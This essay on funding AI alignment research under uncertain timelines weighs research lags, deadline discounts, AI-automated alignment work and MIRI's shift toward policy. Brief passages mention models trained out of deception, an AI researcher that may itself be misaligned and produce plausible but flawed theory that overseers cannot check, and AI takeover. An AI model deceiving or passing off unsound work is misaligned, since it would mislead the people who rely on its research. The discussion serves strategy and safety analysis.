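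Halstead was among those who moved their date to 2027 in November, so his August tail is probably longer than the one he would give now. Still, forecasters who gave something under 4 per cent and believed three months later that it had happened had distributions that were too narrow, which is a reason to keep a wide distribution around the new date too. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that there is not enough evidence to pin the date down and that people should plan for a wide range of dates, which affects the community's portfolio of work even more than any individual's choices. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails without a fallback when AI takes longer.

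### Whether slow research can wait

Slow research may be very valuable if the deadline is decades away, but that isn't enough to decide whether to fund it now, because someone could still start the same project in five years.

Suppose the funder in the third row can hold the money for five years and spend it only if the deadline has not passed. There is a 43 per cent chance that it will not have passed, and in that case the funder would raise the probability of the slow path from 30 to 60 per cent. Waiting would cut the expected value of the project with 15 per cent depreciation from 55 to 30 per cent of its full value, but the value of the slowest project would fall only from 15 to 12 per cent. In this example it makes sense to fund the fast work now and keep some of the money for the slow work.

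In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) reached a related conclusion about existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Other things equal, he prefers earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will come, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these problems later. He suggests that scenarios in which AI comes soon may be getting too little attention. He considered them relatively unlikely, but if AI does come soon, there will be no later chance to prepare.

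Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the deadline falls within five years, and that people will have spent 10 million dollars preparing for that case by then, compared with 100 million for the case where it falls later. If every doubling of spending achieves the same amount, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the probability of the case divided by the spending on it. That is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 for the early case and 0.8 / 100 = 0.008 for the late one. An extra dollar therefore does two and a half times as much good in the early case, even though that case is only a quarter as likely.

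The formula for D leaves this out, because it gives a result the same value whether the deadline comes early or late. D therefore overstates the value of slow research if the field keeps growing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reports that funding from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, grew by an estimated 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. It looks for the best schedule for spending that money and concludes that the community should probably spend more now. That schedule suits someone who controls the whole budget, but a funder who controls only part of it also has to guess how the others will respond, since they may cut back on whatever that funder supports.

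There is a good argument for starting some slow work early. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed serial depth as one consideration in a 2014 essay on when work to reduce existential risk does the most good. Some research consists of steps that each need the result of the one before, so a larger team cannot make up for a late start. If a theory of alignment needs ten such steps of two years each, a hundred million dollars in year 15 achieves less than a small grant today. The waiting example understates the case for starting early because it assumes that the lag would be the same whenever the project began.

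Ord also gave reasons for waiting and for starting early. Nearsightedness favours waiting, since people closer to a risk can see better what work it needs. Setting the field's direction, improving one's own skills and recruiting more people are all more valuable when done early. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on those and leaving most of the research on specific risks for later. That decade ended in 2024, so on his schedule it is now time for direct research. The case for more recruitment is also weaker under current timelines, because a student who starts a doctorate this year will finish after many of the median dates in the forecast table.

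Researchers can better predict what AI systems will look like if the systems arrive soon. If AI arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble today's models, and experiments on those models are likely to transfer. If it takes 25 years, the design may be very different, and general theory is more likely than those experiments to still apply. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes the same point using climate change. Large damage in the next ten years would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects rather than the slow build-up of emissions, so which work is useful depends on the time frame.

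### Research that moves the deadline

So far S(k) has been fixed, which assumes that researchers can't change the date. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) presents a model in which science does change it. The model weighs the gains in income and health from science against the harm that people could do with new biotechnology. Faster science brings both forward, so a dangerous capability that would have appeared in year ten might appear in year nine.

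Clancy's results depend heavily on the lag between science and the new risks. When he revised the paper in 2024, he shortened this lag to bring it closer to forecasts, which made the estimated returns to science much lower, though still strongly positive. In productivity studies, by contrast, a shorter lag between research and its benefits raises the return.

Alignment research can also bring the deadline closer if a technique that makes models easier to control makes them more useful and so attracts more investment in AI. Suppose a successful project moved the median deadline from 10 years to 9, with a constant hazard. Every other project in the field would lose value, about 3 per cent for those with 15 per cent depreciation and 16 per cent for those that peak at year 24. In a field with hundreds of projects, the combined loss could easily exceed the value of the project that caused it.

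Delaying AI would raise the expected value of alignment research. If an agreement between AI companies moved the median timeline from 4 years to 10, research with 15 per cent depreciation would keep 72 per cent of its value instead of 53. Research that peaks at year 24 would keep 18 per cent instead of 2, so someone who mainly funds basic alignment theory would get eight times as much from each dollar.

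## Adjusting the historical lags for alignment research

The deadline discounts in the last section used lags that economists measured mostly on American farms. Alignment research also has gestation, adoption and depreciation stages, but nobody has measured how long they last, so a funder has to take the farm lag stage by stage and adjust the parts that clearly differ.

### Adoption by a few companies

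Alston and colleagues say farm innovations take at least 10 to 15 years to spread, after a research stage of perhaps the same length. Much of the time they take to spread is due to the number of farmers, who each decided separately whether to try something new. The United States had 6.4 million farms in 1920 and still had 3.6 million in 1960. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI systems. If they all used a method in their next training runs, it could reach most of the systems that matter within months.

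The small number of adopters also has a drawback. A country's wheat harvest is only slightly smaller when a few farmers ignore a good variety, but if one of five leading AI developers ignores an alignment method, that company may be the one that loses control of its system.

Developers also need a reason to adopt a method. Some farmers will never plant genetically engineered corn, because they don't have the pests it resists or because buyers might pay less for it. Adoption can also reverse. The share of American farms with a telephone fell from 40 per cent in 1920 to 25 per cent in 1940, which Alston and colleagues think may reflect the Depression and the war. An AI developer falling behind its competitors could drop a safety method that made its models slower or less useful. A lag of a few months is therefore a reasonable assumption only for methods that don't reduce performance.

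Alignment methods may also stop working sooner than crop varieties do, because a method could fail whenever developers change how they train their models.

### How shuttle breeding shortened gestation

Whether gestation can also shrink depends on what takes up the time. In the best-measured case, Norman Borlaug used shuttle breeding to cut the time needed to develop a wheat variety in Mexico from about 10 years to 5.

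Breeders at the time made one cross per growing season and worked in the region where farmers would grow the wheat. Borlaug planted his wheat in November in Sonora, an irrigated area at sea level in the north-west. He harvested it in early May and immediately planted the selected seed near Toluca, on a cool plateau at 2,650 metres. In November he sent the new harvest back to Sonora, which gave him two breeding cycles a year.

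According to the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, the method drew much criticism at first and wide acclaim later. Because the plants had to do well in two very different places, the surviving varieties also resisted more diseases and suited a wide range of conditions, which probably made them easier to adopt elsewhere.

Doubling the number of cycles can halve the total time only if nearly all of that time goes into cycles. If f is the share of a project's time that a new process speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

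`new duration = old duration × ((1 − f) + f / s)`

For Borlaug, f was close to 1 and s was 2. If AI instead made experiments ten times faster, but experiments took up only half of a project's time, the project would take 55 per cent as long as before. Even instant experiments could not bring it below 50 per cent.

Some alignment research resembles wheat breeding. Researchers train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again, so much of the delay is waiting for the next cycle. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, most of the time goes into finding the right concepts, and there is no equivalent to growing two wheat crops a year instead of one.

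The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has worked on alignment since about 2003, provides a little evidence about lags in alignment research. MIRI (2024) says it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the second effort had largely failed. One organisation's record can't establish an average, but this one doesn't support a gestation lag of only a few years.

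### One project or an average

A funder chooses between a few projects, whose lags can differ widely from the national average, which covers thousands of projects. For example, the wheat varieties American farmers grew around 2000 had an average age of about 12 years, but the ten oldest averaged 38.7 years and the ten youngest 1.1.

The average lag can badly mislead a funder when there is a deadline. If half the projects in a field deliver their whole effect after 2 years and the other half after 30, the mean lag is 16 years. With a median deadline of 4 years, there is a 6 per cent chance that the deadline is at least 16 years away. But the quick projects have a 71 per cent chance of arriving in time and the slow ones less than 1 per cent, so a project picked at random keeps 36 per cent of its value on average. A funder who can identify the quick projects and funds only those keeps 71 per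 cent.

Funders should therefore start with the project itself. They can ask how many steps remain, which depend on each other, and who would use the result. They can then use the historical lag to check their answers.

### Halving each stage

Splitting the lag into stages shows which one a funder should most want to shorten. Suppose a project has a gestation lag of g years, after which adoption rises in equal steps to 100 per cent over a years. Meanwhile the result loses 15 per cent of its remaining usefulness each year. The weights are zero before year g, and after that they are proportional to:

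`w_n = (share of users in year n) × 0.85^(n−g)`

The table starts from ten years of gestation and ten of adoption, roughly the pattern of a farm innovation. It gives the deadline discount D for three median deadlines, assuming a constant yearly hazard.

| Version of the project | Median of 4 years | 10 years | 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestation 10 years, adoption 10 years | 6% | 29% | 59% |
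| Adoption halved to 5 years | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| Gestation halved to 5 years | 14% | 42% | 68% |
| Both halved | 17% | 46% | 71% |
| Gestation 10 years, everyone adopts at once | 9% | 36% | 65% |

Halving the gestation lag raises D more than halving the adoption lag in every column. When the median time to the deadline is 4 years, halving the gestation lag more than doubles D, while halving the adoption lag adds about one percentage point. This is because the gestation lag multiplies D by the chance that the result is ready before the deadline. With a ten-year gestation lag and the same median, that chance is 18 per cent, so D could not exceed 18 per cent even if adoption were instant.

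D leaves out one advantage of quick adoption, which is that users get the result while it is still fresh. Because of this, halving the adoption stage raises the total effect by 39 per cent even with no deadline, whereas halving gestation leaves the total unchanged. With this gain included, halving adoption multiplies the project's expected value by 1.7 when the median is 4 years, and halving gestation multiplies it by 2.4. When the median is 10 years, the factors are 1.5 for adoption and 1.4 for gestation. The two are about equal when the median is 8 years.

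Alignment research is probably already adopted faster than agricultural research, so a funder with a short timeline should worry mostly about gestation, the time it takes research to produce something usable. The agricultural lags are too pessimistic for a method that is nearly finished, but they are roughly right for a theory that is ten years from being usable.

### Evidence that AI shortens research

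AI could shorten the lags in alignment research, as a second growing season each year did in wheat breeding. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026. The AI company gave its model Claude ten common failures, such as deception, and let it repeatedly propose and test fixes. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the target scores without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Anthropic had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

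On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the AI, because the 28 human researchers each proposed ideas once, without being able to test or revise them. The task also suits automation. According to Anthropic, Claude was working on alignment post-training, the late phase of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and each attempt produced a score. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had beaten human researchers on another such problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

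Choosing a question and judging the answer look much harder to automate. Anthropic chose the failures and the benchmarks in these tests, so Claude had to do neither. In David Africa's moderate forecast of which alignment tasks AI could take over, people will be able to delegate open-ended experimental work by mid-2027 but not a full research cycle. In his aggressive forecast, researchers will mostly be managing AIs by then.

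Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should be able to check much of the experimental work an automated researcher produces, because they have a good record of checking ordinary experimental science. Conceptual work is harder to check because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. He adds that automated experimental research could help a great deal with automating the rest of alignment research.

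Measurements of overall speed differ. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of AI development. Two months later, the METR report that Lifland and colleagues relied on estimated that Anthropic was working at about twice its historical pace. Anthropic may have sped up in between, or it and METR may have measured different things.

Even a real doubling of research speed helps alignment only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose AI doubles the speed of both. The gestation of a theory falls from ten years to five and the median deadline from four years to two, so the chance that the theory is ready in time stays at 18 per cent. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 already include AI's acceleration of AI research. A funder who combines such a forecast with a lag measured at human speed counts the acceleration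 that shortens the deadline but not the acceleration that shortens the lag. But applying the same speedup to both, as the example does, overstates the theory's chances if AI is better at improving benchmark scores than at finding new concepts.

### The case for a heavy discount

In a comment on a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. That is close to the table's figure of 9 per cent for a theory that needs ten years and that developers then adopt at once, with a median deadline of 4 years.

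His main argument is that if AI is months or a few years away, working on deep theory takes time away from policy and from making current systems safer. He also doubts that agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and thinks a mistaken theory could mislead the AI researchers who inherit it.

The tenfold discount depends on a short timeline. With a median timeline of 24 years, the same theory keeps 65 per cent of its value. A post on the same forum, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, points out that the alternative uses of the money also matter. If no approach available now can reduce the risk of a catastrophe, short-term work is worth nothing, and a project with a 9 per cent chance of arriving in time is still the better choice. Anthropic's results make that premise harder to accept, because they show that researchers can reduce bad behaviour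 in current models. It is still unknown whether the same fixes would hold in a system much more capable than its developers.

### Funding slow work for long timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by a group that studies how AI may change society, argues for giving longer timelines more weight. It compares how much good a person can do if AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable in the later scenarios.

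Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to lower it by up to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may manage this. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums and money achieves more when there are years to scale up. Forethought describes its note as rough and has limited confidence in the conclusions.

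David Manheim, who also commented on the 2025 post, thinks people treat their single most likely scenario as if it were certain and so undervalue research that pays off in less likely ones. He adds that superintelligence could still be far off even if a rough form of general AI arrives soon. This fits the result in the last section, where a 30 per cent chance of a slow path accounted for 98 per cent of the slowest project's value.

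The argument does not show that the work has to start now. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, it would have between 2.6 and 9.3 times today's resources in ten years, which a theory project could draw on then. On longer timelines, funders may also be able to pay for research by AIs at roughly human level before superintelligence arrives. Forethought replies that some work for long timelines cannot be delayed without loss. Money for slow research now is therefore best spent on work that a larger field could not catch up on later, such as the long chains of dependent steps Ord had in mind.

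### Starting work for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be useful, because people can later direct capable AI researchers to continue it. Without such agendas, developers would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. His argument holds even for someone who is sure that timelines are short. He thinks it applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few near-term uses.

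How much time people save by starting early depends on what AI can speed up. Suppose a theory needs ten years of human work, and AI researchers arrive after three years and work ten times as fast. If people start now, seven years of work remain when the AI researchers arrive, and they finish it in 0.7 years. If nobody starts before then, the AI researchers need one year to do all the work. The three-year head start therefore brings the result forward by less than four months.

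Now suppose that half of the work is conceptual and AI does not speed it up at all. People who start now finish that half in year 5, the AI does the other half in six months, and the theory is ready after 5.5 years. Without the head start, it is ready after 8.5 years. With a median deadline of 4 years, the chance of finishing in time is 39 per cent with the head start and 23 per cent without it. So the head start saves much time only on the parts that AI is bad at, and people should work on those first.

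If AI is equally good at all parts of alignment research, the case for starting early depends on working out which questions to pursue. A few pages that correctly explain which question matters could be worth more than years of finished proofs.

Someone also has to put the AI researchers to work on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic thinks company leaders will make that choice, so an agenda they don't respect will probably make little progress, and its supporters should spend much of their effort on building credibility. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees because he expects at least one leading company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, which would let outside researchers run the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira answers that companies will keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can do it. Thane Ruthenis adds that a 90-day lag behind the best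 model matters little today but could matter a great deal if progress accelerates. An agenda that can advance on modest computing power is safer for a funder, because Wentworth's plan could then work even if Teixeira is right.

Another commenter raises the more serious problem that the AI doing the research may itself be misaligned. Bad work is hardest to catch in conceptual research, where Carlsmith thinks evaluation is weakest. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Nesov's strategy fails if people cannot tell a sound theory from a plausible one. Research on how to check an agenda's results is therefore more valuable than its author might expect, because it is useful whoever finishes the theory.

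Wentworth's own reason for doing theory under short timelines, from his older post *The Plan*, is that he expected even partial progress on fundamental understanding to be worth far more than extra effort on anything else. If time ran out, researchers would build what they could from the best understanding they had. On this view, a theory becomes usable gradually, so the gestation lag in the table is too long. But nobody has shown how much a half-finished theory of agency would help a developer.

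### Buying time instead

MIRI went furthest in acting on a pessimistic view of the lag. In its 2024 strategy update, it said that it no longer expected the alignment field to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a pause lasting "a very long time". MIRI continued some technical research, and in December 2024 it repeated that alignment research had gone far too slowly (MIRI 2024).

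MIRI's timelines alone don't explain this. When it polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for general AI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. If the median is 9 years and the hazard is constant, a theory that needs ten years would have a 46 per cent chance of being ready in time.

Most of the disagreement is about gestation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in an exchange quoted below MIRI's post that he no longer believed today's civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. With a median deadline of 9 years, a theory that needed 40 years would have a 5 per cent chance of arriving in time. A pause that moved the median to 20 years would raise that chance to 25 per cent, and one that moved it to 40 years would raise it to 50 per cent. This is why MIRI wants a halt lasting decades. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the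 time to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

A commenter on the post draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The commenter thinks people could solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only some 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches, and many of them share the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through, before Einstein showed in 1905 that they did not need it. Conceptual progress can be hard to see until it suddenly arrives. The decades of searching still count toward the lag, but the example shows that a field can be slow more because it started from a wrong assumption than because its problem is hard. If this is true of alignment, funders should pay for new approaches before they give up on theory.

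Not all of MIRI's staff agreed. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote to the update that MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term was still research, and that MIRI should do more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards. That work has a much shorter gestation lag than a full theory of alignment and would be useful both before and during a pause.

When MIRI changed its strategy, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with MIRI that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down AI. Another expected MIRI to have little political influence but to discourage people from doing technical research. MIRI concedes that its policy work is very unlikely to succeed, but says every other plan it knows of looks even less likely to work. The strategy would be a mistake if governments refuse to act and MIRI's pessimism keeps away people who might have found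 a faster way to solve alignment.
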